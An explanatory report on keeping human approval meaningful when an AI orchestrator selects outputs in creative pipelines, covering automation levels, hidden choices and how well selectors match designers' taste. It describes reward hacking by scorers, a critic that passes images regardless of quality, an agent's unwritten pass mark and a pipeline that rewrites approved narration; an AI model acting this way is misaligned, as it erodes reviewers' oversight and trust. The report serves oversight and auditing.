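# Keeping human approval meaningful in creative pipelines where an AI orchestrator selects the outputs

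## What the orchestrator does and what the reviewer is there for

A multi-model creative pipeline is a chain of generative AI models that turns a written brief into finished media. One model may write the script, another draw the stills, and others animate them, compose the music and voice the narration. Another AI system, the orchestrator, plans the job, sends each step to a model and decides what happens to the result. Many steps produce several alternative outputs, called candidates, and the team will usually use one. The selector is the model or scoring rule that ranks, rejects or chooses candidates, and it may be part of the orchestrator. An approval gate is a point where the pipeline should stop until a person accepts, changes or rejects the work.

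Approval gates can stay in place while the software takes over choosing the outputs. A reviewer who used to compare eight images may, after some months and a few changed settings, be confirming one image that the software chose, and may later see nothing until the campaign is live. This can happen without anyone deciding on it. Most measurements of how approval weakens come from coding agents and advertising platforms, and no known study follows the whole process through creative work.

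### From brief to finished cut

Luma Agents, which the Californian company Luma launched in March 2026, is a fairly typical current system. *How Do I Get the Best Results Working with Luma Agents?*, a guide by Roebuck from Luma's support staff, divides a video job into six phases. The agent first writes a shot-by-shot plan with characters, settings, camera movements and timings. It then draws reference poses of each recurring character, so that faces stay the same from shot to shot. Next, it creates the keyframes, the still images that open and close each shot. Video models turn each pair of keyframes into a clip, audio models add music or a voiceover, and a final assembly step joins the clips with captions, logos and an end card. A commercial of 30 to 40 seconds with six or more characters takes 15 to 25 minutes from brief to final cut.

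Roebuck names the plan and the keyframes as checkpoints for the user, and adds that the agent will "often" pause before production to present its summary of the request. A user who wants it to wait after every asset has to say so at the start of the session. Publication comes after all six phases. In its launch announcement, Luma listed required human review before public release among its safeguards for enterprise customers, but did not specify what the reviewer must look at.

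The agent also chooses the model for each step. According to Manoila's *Luma Agents FAQ* (2026), it reads the prompt for requirements such as style, format and motion, compares the available models on performance, speed and output quality, and sets the parameters itself. The user can name a model instead, though Barona's *Welcome To Luma Agents* presents manual control as an option for advanced users. Barona's *The Luma Agent* (2026) distinguishes Brainstorm Mode, which is for planning and renders nothing, from Create Mode, in which the agent selects models and generates output.

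Adobe's equivalent is Firefly AI Assistant, which has been in public beta since April 2026 and works through Adobe's own applications, including Photoshop and Premiere. According to Adobe's *Firefly AI Assistant overview*, the user describes an outcome, and the assistant breaks it into steps and selects the tools. It also selects the model, from Adobe or a partner company, unless the user specifies one. In November, Adobe (2026) added a Plan Mode, which lets the user review, edit and approve the plan before work starts or "let it run on its own". Adobe is also previewing always-on agents that sort files, check quality and prepare content for different channels in the background. Constantin (2026) reports in *Adobe Firefly agent now plans the work and picks the AI model* that these agents will reach beta in early 2027 and that creators will set the goal and review the plan first. Users who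 approve a plan do so before there is any output to look at.

Both systems also assess their own work, and Luma has said more about how its system does this. Its launch announcement promises "iterative self-critique". *What Is the Red Thumbs Down Icon in Luma Agents?* (Roebuck, May 2026) describes a built-in quality judge that compares every output with the project brief and puts a red thumbs-down on those it scores as substandard. Rejected outputs stay on the canvas, and the user still pays for them. The agent may then generate a replacement unprompted, which costs more credits. Users can forbid these retries but cannot switch the judge off. Roebuck acknowledges that the judge is often too strict. Luma was then developing a replacement for it, Zak, that could cancel some generations before they finish. This would save money, but reviewers could not rescue a cancelled image as they can one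 that was finished and marked with a thumbs-down.

Adobe and Luma describe user control in much the same way. Adobe's *Firefly AI Assistant now available in public beta* (2026) assigns the creative decisions to the user, including "choosing what works". Roebuck tells Luma's customers that their judgment takes priority over the judge's. These company descriptions include no figures on how often the router picks the model a user would have picked, or how often users overrule anything. Adobe's *Introducing Firefly AI Assistant* also gives a common assurance, that users can step in at any point. This is weaker than an approval gate, because the work continues if nobody steps in.

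### Recommend, pick, proceed

People tend to delegate the choice to the orchestrator in three stages. At the recommend stage, the orchestrator shows the reviewer the candidates and recommends one. At the pick stage, it shows only its choice and asks for approval. At the proceed stage, it uses its choice without asking.

Take an invented campaign of 20 assets, with 8 candidates for each, 160 in all.

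| Stage | What the reviewer sees | If the reviewer does nothing | What it costs to disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend | All 160 candidates, with a favourite marked in each set of eight | The job waits | A click on a different candidate |
| Pick | 20 candidates, one per asset | The job waits | A rejection, then a search through the discards or a new generation |
| Proceed | No candidates before use | The work moves on, possibly to publication | Finding out that a choice took place, then undoing what rests on it |

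The recommend and pick stages look the same on an organisation chart because the pipeline stops for a person at both. At the pick stage, however, 140 candidates have already been removed, and the reviewer can't know whether the best one was among them. An override, a decision that differs from the selector's choice, is also harder at this stage, even though the reviewer's formal powers are the same. A reviewer at the recommend stage can prefer candidate five without giving a reason, whereas at the pick stage they have to find fault with the image on the screen, often explain the fault to the machine in words, and spend credits and time on an alternative that may be worse.

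At the proceed stage, a wrong choice is harder to fix the more the pipeline has built on it by the time somebody notices. If the wrong actor's face went into the character references, for example, every later shot will show that face. Roebuck advises Luma's users to fix a single keyframe or clip during production because that is far more efficient than rendering the whole video again.

A stage describes one choice, so a product can be at several stages at once. Luma's thumbs-down is a kind of recommendation, since the flagged image stays in view, while the automatic retry that may follow is a small case of proceeding. According to Google's documentation, the agent in its video tool Flow asks permission by default before any action that uses the customer's credits, and a setting called "Never" turns this off. The default protects the customer's budget by letting them decide whether to generate,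 but it doesn't settle who chooses among the results.

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) proposed a similar scale for remotely operated underwater vehicles, with ten levels running from a human who does everything to a computer that acts alone. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) restated the scale in the form most people now cite. At level four, the computer suggests one alternative, which is close to the recommend stage. At level five, it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, which is the pick stage. From level seven upwards, it acts first, and the levels differ only in whether the human hears about it afterwards, so this report counts them all as proceeding. Level six falls between picking and proceeding because the human has a limited time to veto. For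 example, a pipeline that publishes at five o'clock unless somebody objects has a reviewer but does not need the reviewer's explicit approval.

Parasuraman and colleagues also separated four functions that a designer can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A creative team could let the orchestrator generate and score candidates freely, leave the selection to a person, and automate resizing and delivery. They point out that automation changes the work people do as well as replacing some of it. When the orchestrator makes the selection, the reviewer inspects its choice instead of comparing candidates.

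### Why teams hand over the choosing

There are good reasons to delegate selection, starting with volume. If each candidate in the example is a 30-second video, playing all 160 once takes 80 minutes, while playing the 20 chosen ones takes ten. Adapting the campaign for ten markets, with new candidates for each, would produce 1,600 videos and require more than 13 hours of viewing before any comparison. Luma advertises fifty variants by the end of the day. If a team buys such a system for its output and then has a person watch every candidate, review replaces production as the bottleneck.

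Much of the work is also dull. Adobe's June announcement of new features (2026) gave the example of making 50 versions of a file from a spreadsheet, and few designers would insist on comparing eight renderings of each themselves. Adobe's *The age of creative agents* (2026) describes marketing teams under pressure to produce more content and refresh it faster, with agents to "handle the grind". The pressure is real, though Adobe is describing it to sell a product. Adobe's *Firefly Creative Production for Enterprise overview* describes teams that run large batches and focus human attention on exceptions instead of on every asset. Under that arrangement, every unflagged asset is at the proceed stage, and the flagging rule determines what a person sees.

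The evidence for savings is weaker than the argument for them. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, reports, citing earlier research in its own pages, that AI-assisted production can cut the time to make a commercial from weeks to about ten days and reduce costs by up to 60%. Those figures cover whole productions, and 60% is the maximum, so the share that comes from automatic selection is unknown. Delegation can also add costs, as Luma's unrequested retries show.

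Creators seem to want both AI help and the final say. In an Adobe survey of more than 16,000 creators, reported in June, 75% described creative AI as integrated or essential to how they work, and 85% wanted the final creative decision always to remain theirs. The survey comes from a vendor, and the second statement is easy to agree with. Still, a person can care a lot about the final decision and be glad to hand off the many small ones before it, as long as those earlier decisions haven't already determined the result.

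### Faults, taste and responsibility

Whether a delegated choice matters depends on what the review is for. Part of the reviewer's job is to catch faults, such as a hand with six fingers, a misspelled brand name or a logo in last year's colours. Colleagues would mostly agree on these once somebody pointed them out, and the reviewer needs to see only the version that will run to catch them. A machine can do some of this checking. Luma's judge, for example, commonly flags drifting faces, malformed hands and impossible reflections.

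Review is also where a person expresses taste or intent. Two candidates may both be free of faults, but only one may be what the client meant or what the art director wants once they see it. There is no correct answer to check against, and people usually need to see alternatives to discover their preference. Roebuck remarks that many creators find some of their best work among images marked with a red thumbs-down, but offers no numbers. If that is even roughly right, a selector that hid flagged images would hide good work because of faults such as malformed hands.

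The reviewer also takes responsibility for the work, approving it in the organisation's name and answering for it later to a client, a regulator or a court. This requires the authority to stop publication and enough information to judge the work. Adobe's *Firefly AI Assistant FAQ* shows how easily a reviewer could have the authority without the information. Adobe considers the output of its own Firefly models safe for commercial use, but makes the user responsible for deciding whether a partner model suits the project. Unless the user names a model, the assistant may choose either kind. If the approval step shows the image but not which model made it, the reviewer can't tell whether that decision was needed.

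An approval gate can serve one of these purposes and fail another. The pick stage is adequate for catching faults, since all 20 assets that will run are on the screen, but it is poor for taste, because the reviewer can reject an asset but can't compare it with alternatives. A marketing director who signs off a sheet of 20 thumbnails has taken responsibility for the campaign but will almost certainly miss the typo four seconds into the eleventh video. A freelance checker working through a list may find the typo but has no standing to answer for the campaign. "A human approves everything" is true in all of these cases, so a buyer or auditor learns little from hearing it.

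A reviewer's attention can also fail at a gate that suits its purpose. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when available evidence shows it is wrong. It can affect the first decision of the day. For example, the system marks candidate three, and the reviewer misses the extra finger. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that follows many approval requests, most of them harmless, so it develops only over a queue. Showing all eight candidates may help with bias because it gives the reviewer some evidence to weigh against the system's pick. But if a team responds to a bad pick by adding gates at the plan, the keyframes and the finished clip, it can cause fatigue by turning 20 requests into 60, nearly all of them for work with nothing wrong with it.

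## Listing the choices the orchestrator already makes

Before a team decides where to put approval gates, it needs to know which choices the orchestrator already makes without human approval. Ranking finished images is an obvious one. Others look like settings or housekeeping, such as how to interpret the brief, which model to use, how many candidates to make, and when to stop retrying. For the inventory, a selection is any point where several results were possible and one went forward.

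One way to build the list is to work backwards from a finished asset. For each step, the team records the input, the output, the other possible outputs and what happened to them. The settings file and each model's standing instructions will show the written rules, but the rest has to come from logs. *WeVisCut* (2026) describes an agent that builds long videos from a narration script, keeps a trace of calls, returns and failures, and separates planned content from files it has actually produced. An auditor needs roughly that much detail. If a vendor's product records less, the inventory will have gaps, and the team should record those too, because they mark choices that nobody can inspect.

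### Choices before the first image

The orchestrator can make major creative choices when it first interprets the brief. *Co-Director* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an advertising system from Google that picks a creative direction before it generates any visuals. The system chooses one of three messages (the product's usefulness, its lifestyle appeal or a comparison with a competitor), one of three ways to tell the story and one of four looks, which makes 36 possible combinations. A language model makes an initial guess based on the product and the target audience, and an algorithm then adjusts it using an AI judge's scores for finished videos. Many marketing directors would expect to decide themselves whether an advertisement compares the product with a competitor.

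Software may then rewrite the prompt. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* documents a tool that is on by default for several Imagen 3 and 4 models. Its example prompt is for a Van Gogh-style oil painting of a raccoon in formal clothes and a top hat. The tool expands this into two much longer prompts, both adding a white shirt, a bow tie, dramatic shadows and a background of blue, green and yellow. These additions are harmless here, but similar ones could determine what a brand's spokesperson wears. Google's interface returns the rewritten prompt only if the original has fewer than 30 words, so a team that writes long, careful prompts can't see what the tool changed.

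OpenAI's *Image generation* guide describes a similar automatic revision, but here the response includes the revised text, so a pipeline can log it. In the guide's example, the model adds that a cat and an otter are "cute and friendly". By default, the model also chooses whether to make a new image or edit an existing one, and developers can let it choose the size, quality and background.

The inventory should also include how each task was routed to a model. Barona describes Luma's agents as routing tasks "automatically or selectively", so the entry should record which applied to each asset.

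The number of candidates is also a choice, even when it is a default. Google's interface makes four images unless the developer asks for fewer. *MVAgent* (Kong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for multi-shot films that renders four candidates per shot during training and continues from the best one. In use, it makes only one attempt at each final shot. A reviewer of such a pipeline has no alternatives to compare, possibly because of one number in a file that only engineers read.

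### The generate, criticise and retry loop

Once generation starts, many of the selections happen inside a loop. One model makes something, another criticises it, and the pipeline either moves on or tries again. InterleaveThinker, which produces illustrated sequences such as step-by-step drawing guides, has a simple version. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *InterleaveThinker*, divide the work as follows:

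1. A planner writes instructions and prompts for the whole sequence at the start, and usually decides how many steps it will have.
2. A generator makes an image from the current prompt and the previous step's image.
3. A critic compares the images before and after the step with the prompt, and returns True or False.
4. After a False, the critic rewrites the prompt and the generator tries again. The step ends at the first True or after five tries.

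The published system runs without human gates. In this outline, the comments in capitals mark where a team could add them:

```
plan = interpret(brief)            # PERSON: compare the plan with the brief
previous = none

for step in plan:
    prompt = step.prompt           # PERSON: read the prompt actually sent
    tries = 0
    repeat:
        output = generate(prompt, previous)
        tries = tries + 1
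        passed, prompt = criticise(previous, output, step.prompt, prompt)
    until passed or tries == 5
                                   # PERSON: see every try and why the loop ended
    previous = output              # the next step builds on this image

deliver(all outputs)               # PERSON: final approval
```

The critic checks each image against the planner's prompt, so if the planner misread the brief, every image can pass and the sequence can still be wrong. The critic also makes creative decisions. For a first image, it is instructed to fill in visual details that the user may have implied but did not state. The loop ends when an image passes or when the generator has used up its five tries. If the log stores only the image that was kept, a reviewer can't tell which happened.

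Retrying improves the results, so there is good reason to keep the loop. On their main benchmark, Zheng and colleagues measured an image score of 61.8 out of 100 with one try per step, 72.0 with three and 74.0 with five. However, a critic they trained on unfiltered data often returned True whatever the image looked like. Such a critic would end most loops on the first try, and a manager who saw only the number of retries might think the pipeline was efficient.

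*VideoGen-Agent* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) leaves more of the stopping decision to the agent, which has tools for searching, generating and checking, and makes one tool call per turn. The run ends when the agent declares the task complete and every requested segment exists, or when it runs out of turns (10 in training and 20 in evaluation). Each successful retry replaces the previous version of that segment. The agent's instructions are to keep the latest version, without ranking the versions or going back. If it stops after a third attempt that is worse than the second, the third goes into the video.

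In its multi-shot videos, the last frame of each segment becomes the starting image for the next, so if a segment is replaced, the agent has to remake the later ones that depend on it. When a prompt names a particular person, the agent also searches the web, receives up to five pictures and picks one as the reference for that person's appearance.

During training, VideoGen-Agent developed a pass mark for its clips. A checking tool measures the share of sampled frames in which it detects a requested object, and the agent came to accept clips that scored about 0.6 or higher and regenerate the rest. Li and colleagues report this as an observed tendency that appears in neither the code nor the instructions. An inventory drawn from the settings file would miss it, so the team should also run some test jobs and note which outputs the orchestrator keeps.

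*Auto-Director* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) assembles videos from existing footage. Its critic gives each scene two scores from 1 to 5, one for how well the footage fits the narration and the facts, and the other for its appearance and pacing. A scene passes if it gets at least 4 on both, and the system then freezes it and skips it in later rounds. The critic sends failing scenes back to earlier stages for different footage, a script change, new framing or new timing. The loop ends when every scene passes or after three rounds.

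The script change needs its own row in an inventory. If no suitable clip exists, the planning agent rewrites the narration to suit the footage it can find. This may be sensible in a documentary about butterflies, but in an advertisement it could change the wording of a product claim after a lawyer has approved it. The loop as a whole is still useful. When Chen and colleagues removed the critic, the average factual accuracy score from an AI judge fell from 4.34 to 3.82 out of 5.

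Systems also differ in what they do when they reach their limit. Co-Director, by Song and colleagues, returns the best attempt so far, while VideoGen-Agent returns the latest complete sequence. *WeVisCut* tries to deliver a video from whatever is available when it reaches its call limit. The inventory should therefore record why each loop ended as well as what it produced.

### What a shortlist leaves out

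A shortlist is easy to overlook as a selection because the reviewer still gets to choose. Suppose the orchestrator in the example campaign shows the reviewer three of the eight candidates for each of the 20 assets. The software has then removed 100 of the 160 candidates before the reviewer picks any. If its rule were unrelated to the reviewer's taste, the reviewer's favourite of the eight would be among the three only 37.5% of the time. A good selector should do better, but one that selects mainly for technical cleanliness could do worse if the reviewer likes rougher work. Narrowing the options to a few is level three on the scale that Parasuraman and colleagues restated, just below suggesting a single option.

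Auto-Director, by Chen and colleagues, makes its shortlist from captions alone. A model first captions every shot in the library from its frames. The system then compares a written description of the scene with those captions and keeps the five closest matches, so a beautiful clip with a dull caption may be dropped at this stage. A model goes back to the frames for those five clips only and scores each for meaning, atmosphere and timing, with weights of 50%, 30% and 20%. The clip with the highest total goes into the video.

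The weights can also decide the winner. Say clip A scores 5 for meaning, 3 for atmosphere and 3 for timing, and clip B scores 3, 5 and 4. With Auto-Director's weights, A wins by 4.0 to 3.8. If atmosphere counted for 50% and meaning for 30%, B would win by 4.2 to 3.6. Whoever sets the weights makes a decision about taste for every scene, probably without having seen any of them. *DirectorBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about evaluation, that people with different priorities can disagree about the same video even when its general quality isn't in dispute. The inventory should therefore list the weights and who set them.

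### Why early choices matter most

For one video in the campaign, the orchestrator might make eight candidates at each of four successive steps: the character's look, the keyframes, the clips and the soundtrack. Any candidate at one step could lead to eight at the next, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 × 8, or 4,096, possible paths from the brief to the finished video. The orchestrator makes only 32 candidates, uses four and discards 28. A reviewer who is shown just the final result sees one path.

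Choosing the character's look rules out 3,584 of the 4,096 paths. Choosing the keyframes rules out another 448, choosing the clips another 56, and choosing the soundtrack another seven. If the team lets the reviewer compare all eight soundtracks, all eight versions of the video will have the same character, keyframes and clips. The count exaggerates the loss, since many paths would look alike and some would be bad. Still, a reviewer who dislikes the character can't change it by choosing a different soundtrack.

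Early mistakes can also carry through to the finished video. *CineCoder* (2026) studies agents that stage a scene in 3D before a video model renders it. In one example, a less capable agent's staging hid an object from the viewer as one character handed it to another. The paper's claim that such errors come from staging rather than rendering rests partly on two illustrated examples, but its benchmark results also support it. With the rendering settings fixed, better-trained staging agents led to better videos.

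A reviewer who rejects a faulty clip may therefore be regenerating the wrong thing. *CineForge* (2026) describes a review module that traces a visible defect back from the clip through the prompt, storyboard, script and character assets to find the stage that introduced it. Without a record of those stages, a person would have to guess which one caused the defect.

Late changes can also require changes elsewhere. *Video Generation Meets Agent Harness* (2026), a survey of these systems, notes that a new character reference may affect several shots, a replacement take may alter the cut, and a retimed cut may need changes to the audio. The table gives a rough estimate of the rework, assuming all 20 videos in the campaign use the same character. Each video has six shots, with one keyframe and one clip per shot, plus a soundtrack and a final assembly. The table counts each piece once and ignores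 retries.

| When the reviewer rejects the character's look | Pieces to remake for one video | Pieces to remake for all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Before any keyframes exist | 1 | 1 |
| After the keyframes | 7 | 121 |
| After the clips | 13 | 241 |
| After the soundtracks and final assembly | 15 | 281 |

The last row is an upper limit, because a soundtrack may still fit if the new clips have the same timing. *WeVisCut* describes repair tools that recheck the affected later work and keep whatever is still valid, which also reduces how much must be remade. Even so, a reviewer who would have refused the character on the first day has a strong reason to accept it once changing it means remaking more than 200 pieces.

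Some developers already have their agents check risky decisions early. *VibeVideoAgent* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents that make videos by writing programs. Before writing any code, the agent links requirements quoted from the brief to planned parts of the video. It then tests its riskiest decision on a minimal preview. Across 239 tasks with Claude Opus 5.5, average quality rose from 4.03 to 4.43 out of 5, although a separate score for meeting specifications fell from 99.92% to 98.59%. The system also gave the agent new checking tools, and AI models did the rating, so the gain can't be credited to early checks alone. Checking early still saves work when the reviewer is human, because someone who sees the character before the keyframes exist has only one image to judge and, if necessary, replace.

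### The inventory for the example campaign

The inventory below lists 11 choices, only one of which the reviewer makes. It assumes that the orchestrator makes eight candidates per asset and shows the reviewer the top three. The other settings are invented but resemble those of the systems described above. To reopen a choice, a person needs to know it was made and to have either the rejected alternative or a way to make a new one.

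| Choice | Who or what makes it | Does the pipeline keep the rejected candidates? | Can a person reopen it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting the brief: message, story and look | Orchestrator | No, it records only the plan it chose | Yes, cheaply before work starts; later, most of the work restarts |
| Rewriting the prompt before the first try | Rewriting model, by default | It keeps the original prompt but may not log the new one | Only if the log shows both versions |
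| Routing to a model | Orchestrator, unless the user names a model | There are none, because only one model did the work | Yes, by paying for a new generation |
| Picking the character's reference picture | Orchestrator, from five search results | It keeps links to the other four | Yes, but a late change could mean remaking up to 281 pieces |
| Making eight candidates | An engineer, through a default setting | There are none | Yes, by asking for more |
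| Rejecting candidates below a score | Critic, using a pass mark that an engineer set | Yes, in a folder that reviewers don't normally open | Yes, if the reviewer knows about the folder |
| Rewriting the prompt and retrying | Critic | No, each try overwrites the previous one | No, the reviewer can only order another try |
| Stopping the retries | Critic's pass or the limit of five tries | No, only the last try survives | Yes, but the log must show which ending occurred |
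| Ranking the eight candidates | Selector, using weights that an engineer set | Yes, with their scores | Yes, by changing the weights and ranking again |
| Cutting the list to three | Selector | Yes, but the review screen leaves out the other five | Yes, through a "show all" button |
| Choosing one of the three | Reviewer | Yes, until the campaign closes | Yes, at little cost until later work depends on it |

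## Testing whether the selector chooses as your reviewers would

How much the reviewer in the example campaign loses by seeing only a shortlist depends on how closely the selector's ranking matches the reviewer's own. A team can measure that match, and several published tests with professional designers suggest what to expect.

### How a selector picks a winner

Most selectors are of two kinds. A learned preference scorer takes an image, usually with the brief, and returns a number. Its developers train it on pairs of images that people have compared, adjusting it until the image people preferred tends to get the higher number. The usual formula linking scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

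```
chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^-(score of A - score of B))
```

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 0.2 gives 55%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. A selector that always takes the top score treats a lead of 0.2 the same as a lead of 1.

The other kind of selector is a vision-language model, a general AI model that reads images as well as text. The pipeline sends it the brief, two candidates and a question, such as which has the better typography, and it answers with a letter. Eight candidates make 28 pairs, so ranking the candidates for all 20 assets takes 560 comparisons. A knockout tournament needs only seven comparisons per asset, but one wrong answer eliminates a candidate.

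The standard measure for both kinds is pairwise agreement, the share of pairs in which the selector and a person choose the same candidate. Random choice scores 0.5, so a score of 0.54 is only four percentage points better. Picking a reviewer's favourite from eight candidates is harder. If scores and preferences both follow bell curves, a selector with pairwise agreement of 0.54 will pick the favourite about 16% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a random draw. A selector with agreement of 0.61 will pick it about 25% of the time.

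### When designers compare plausible designs

The test closest to a creative team's daily work is in *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, May 2026), which had ten professional designers judge AI-made logos, posters, flyers, social media posts and similar work. Four image models (FLUX.2 max, GPT Image 1.5, Nano Banana 2 and Seedream 5.0 Lite) each made one design per brief, and the designers compared every pair without knowing which model had made each design.

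The designers worked in two panels of five. One panel judged overall preference, mood, visual hierarchy, colour harmony and typography. The other judged overall preference and whether the colours, layout and text matched the brief. Each of the nine criteria had 80 briefs, for a total of 4,320 pairs.

The researchers then ran nine off-the-shelf systems on the same pairs and measured their agreement with the panel's majority. Three were preference or aesthetic scorers, and six were open-weight vision-language models, which anyone can download. Average agreement across the criteria ranged from 0.499 to 0.543. The best system was HPSv2.1, a scorer whose training data included more than 640,000 human comparisons of AI images. Size didn't help much, as the smallest Qwen model scored 0.530 and one eight times larger scored 0.536. Some systems did better on single criteria, with a high of 0.593 for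 overall preference.

Zhu and colleagues also trained a small model on the designers' own choices, which scored 0.611. They compare this with a ceiling of 0.741, their estimate of how often a single designer agrees with the panel's majority. That ceiling is too high because the majority includes the designer's own vote. Five people tossing coins would score 0.69 on the same measure. The vote splits in the paper imply that two designers chosen at random agree on about 58% of pairs, and that one designer agrees with the majority of the other four about 60% of the time, counting ties as half.

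By that standard, the trained model is about as good as a colleague on average, but it makes different mistakes. When all five designers preferred the same image, the model chose the other one 35% of the time. These were the clearest cases in the data, and an art director could more easily accept such errors on close calls.

The vision-language models had trouble partly because of position bias, a tendency to choose an image because of where it appears in the question. To detect it, the researchers asked about each pair twice, swapping the images the second time. A model that answers "Image A" both times is choosing by position, because Image A is a different picture each time. This happened in 44% of pairs for the least affected model, Gemma 3 27B, and in 87% for the most affected, Kimi-VL.

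The researchers counted such contradictory answers as ties, worth half a point. On the pairs where a model chose the same picture in both orders, its agreement with the designers rose to between 0.55 and 0.66. A pipeline that queries the selector only once per pair, in the order the files arrive, can't distinguish these consistent choices from ones that depend on the order. Querying in both orders doubles the number of calls, to 1,120 for the campaign, but it identifies the pairs where the selector's choice changes when the order is reversed, which are good ones to show to a person.

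### Whose taste the selector should learn

Designers disagree a lot, which limits how well any selector can do. *DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, November 2025) presents 12,000 comparisons of AI-generated mobile app screens. Twenty designers, each with at least a year of professional experience, judged the same 600 pairs. On average, two designers chose the same screen 62.4% of the time. Agreement was highest for forms, at 72%, and fell to between 54% and 57% for login pages, media players and a few other types.

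When the researchers asked the designers to explain their choices on the most contested pairs, they often cited the same features but drew opposite conclusions. Some preferred a calm screen with few options, while others preferred to see more at once. Some thought dark backgrounds looked premium, while others found light ones more trustworthy. More training data with the same mix of preferences won't settle these differences, because the designers want different things.

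Peng and colleagues therefore trained a separate scorer for each designer on that person's own 360 training labels. These personal scorers correctly predicted their designer's choices in new pairs 60.2% of the time. A single scorer trained on all 20 designers' labels reached 57.5%. GPT-5 scored 57.7% without examples and 58.9% when it saw eight relevant choices by the same designer, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 53.7% without examples. The gain from personal labels is under three points and comes from only 20 people, so the result is promising but not settled. It suggests that a few hundred choices by the art director who signs off the work may train a better selector than thousands of choices by strangers.

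Reviewers may not share one taste, so a team should decide whose choices the selector is supposed to reproduce before it tests anything. If two art directors handle different clients, an average of their preferences may suit neither.

### Why some tests give near-perfect scores

Selectors score far higher on other tests. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, October 2026) introduced TasteBench, a set of 250 pairs in which three human experts judged one item better than the other. All five models tested scored 100% on book, brand and technology items, and between 84% and 91% on visual items such as posters and photographs.

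Wu and colleagues warn against reading the perfect scores as mastery of taste. They attribute the scores to the pairs being too easy, as the three experts were unanimous on 247 of the 250. In the original files, always choosing the first item would have scored 95.6%, and a rule that looked only for telltale words in the filenames scored 91.2%. The researchers shuffled the positions before testing the models, so position can't explain the perfect scores. They advise treating a category in which every model scores 100% as unmeasured.

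Qwen3-VL-8B's results support that explanation particularly well. It scored 94.8% on TasteBench and 53.9% on the pairs from Zhu and colleagues, and a vendor could truthfully quote either sort of number. Because the model was the same, the gap must come from the pairs and the way the researchers built and scored the tests.

Newer models have also done well on a more realistic task. *FigmaEval* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to score app designs that 11 AI models had made in the design tool Figma. Professional designers compared the same work without seeing the models' names or the automatic scores. The AI scores agreed with the designers' choices in 76.6% of comparisons.

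Agreement depended heavily on the instructions. It was 65.6% when the judges gave one overall score without set criteria, 71.2% with six broad dimensions, and 76.6% with the full list of 22 detailed criteria. The designs and the judges stayed the same, so a team with a vague selector prompt can easily improve it by adding detailed criteria.

The 76.6% is probably still higher than you would get in a pipeline. Designers preferred the best of the 11 models' work in 78% of its comparisons and the worst one's in 14%, so many pairs set a strong design against a weak one. Eight candidates from one model and one prompt tend to be closer in quality. The same caution applies to *FLOORA* (2026), a study of AI-generated building layouts in which a vision-language judge matched the preferences implied by architects' corrections in 77.5% of about 10,000 pairs.

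| Study | Judges tested | Whose choices they had to match | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | HPSv2.1, PickScore, LAION-Aesthetic, three Qwen3-VL models, Gemma 3 27B, Kimi-VL, InternVL3.5 | Majority of five designers | 0.50 to 0.54; 0.61 for a model trained on the data |
| Peng and colleagues | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, two Qwen3-VL models, the design scorer UIClip | Each of 20 designers separately | 0.54 to 0.58 before training or examples; 0.60 for UIClip with personal labels |
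| Wu and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma 3 12B | Majority of three experts, on mostly easy pairs | 1.00 in three categories; 0.84 to 0.91 on visual items |
| Huang and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Professional designers, on work of very uneven quality | 0.66 without criteria; 0.77 with 22 criteria |

Nobody appears to have tested the newest of these judges on the harder pairs from Zhu and colleagues. They may well beat 0.55 there, so that figure is not an established limit for AI in general. The 0.77 result also doesn't guarantee that a selector built on the same models will suit a particular team's work.

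More reasoning hasn't reliably improved models' design judgments so far, although the evidence comes from older models. In *Can Vision-Language Models Assess Graphic Design Aesthetics?*, An, Sun and colleagues (2026) altered professional designs, for example by moving elements or changing fonts, and asked models to find the damage. Reasoning models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had no clear advantage over models that answer directly. Training on examples that tied a design principle to a specific part of the image did improve results.

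A selector that gives the same answer five times in a row is consistent, but your reviewers may also be evenly split on that choice. Bakshi, Wang and Shahid (2026), in *Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment on Visualization Preference*, showed ten people 24 pairs of charts, all free of standard errors, and put the same pairs to AI models repeatedly. Each of the four leading models they tested, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 Chat, gave more uniform answers than the people did on at least 21 of the 24 pairs. A well-calibrated predictor would have done so on about 11. The study used too few pairs to rank the models.

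### What happens as the number of candidates grows

A selector that picks the highest-scoring image favours both good images and images whose scores are too high, and a larger pool of candidates is likely to contain more of each. Researchers call the harmful side of this over-optimisation, or reward hacking.

Suppose 1% of a model's images have an oversaturated look that the scorer always ranks first and the reviewers dislike. The chance of at least one such image among N candidates is 1 − 0.99^N. With eight candidates, that is 7.7%, so one or two of the campaign's 20 assets would have the fault. With 64 candidates, it is 47%, or nine or ten assets. The scorer is the same in both cases, and a test on random pairs of images would barely detect the problem because few pairs would include an oversaturated image.

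Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out when adding candidates starts to do harm. With 64 candidates, about half of the winners come from the top 1% of scores, so the result depends on how good those candidates really are. If the scorer's errors follow a bell curve of the same width for good and bad candidates, adding candidates keeps helping. If large errors are somewhat more frequent, the benefit levels off. If extreme errors are common enough, then as candidates are added, a very high score stops being evidence of quality and the winner becomes no better than a random candidate. The winner can be worse than random if the scorer makes its biggest errors on the worst candidates.

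The real cases were less alarming than the theory. Gui and colleagues tested scorers on public sets of AI answers in several subjects and found that adding candidates rarely made results worse. The exceptions were all in code generation. In a separate maths test, a scorer that saw the answers without the questions was most accurate when choosing from four candidates, and six percentage points less accurate with 256. None of these tests used images.

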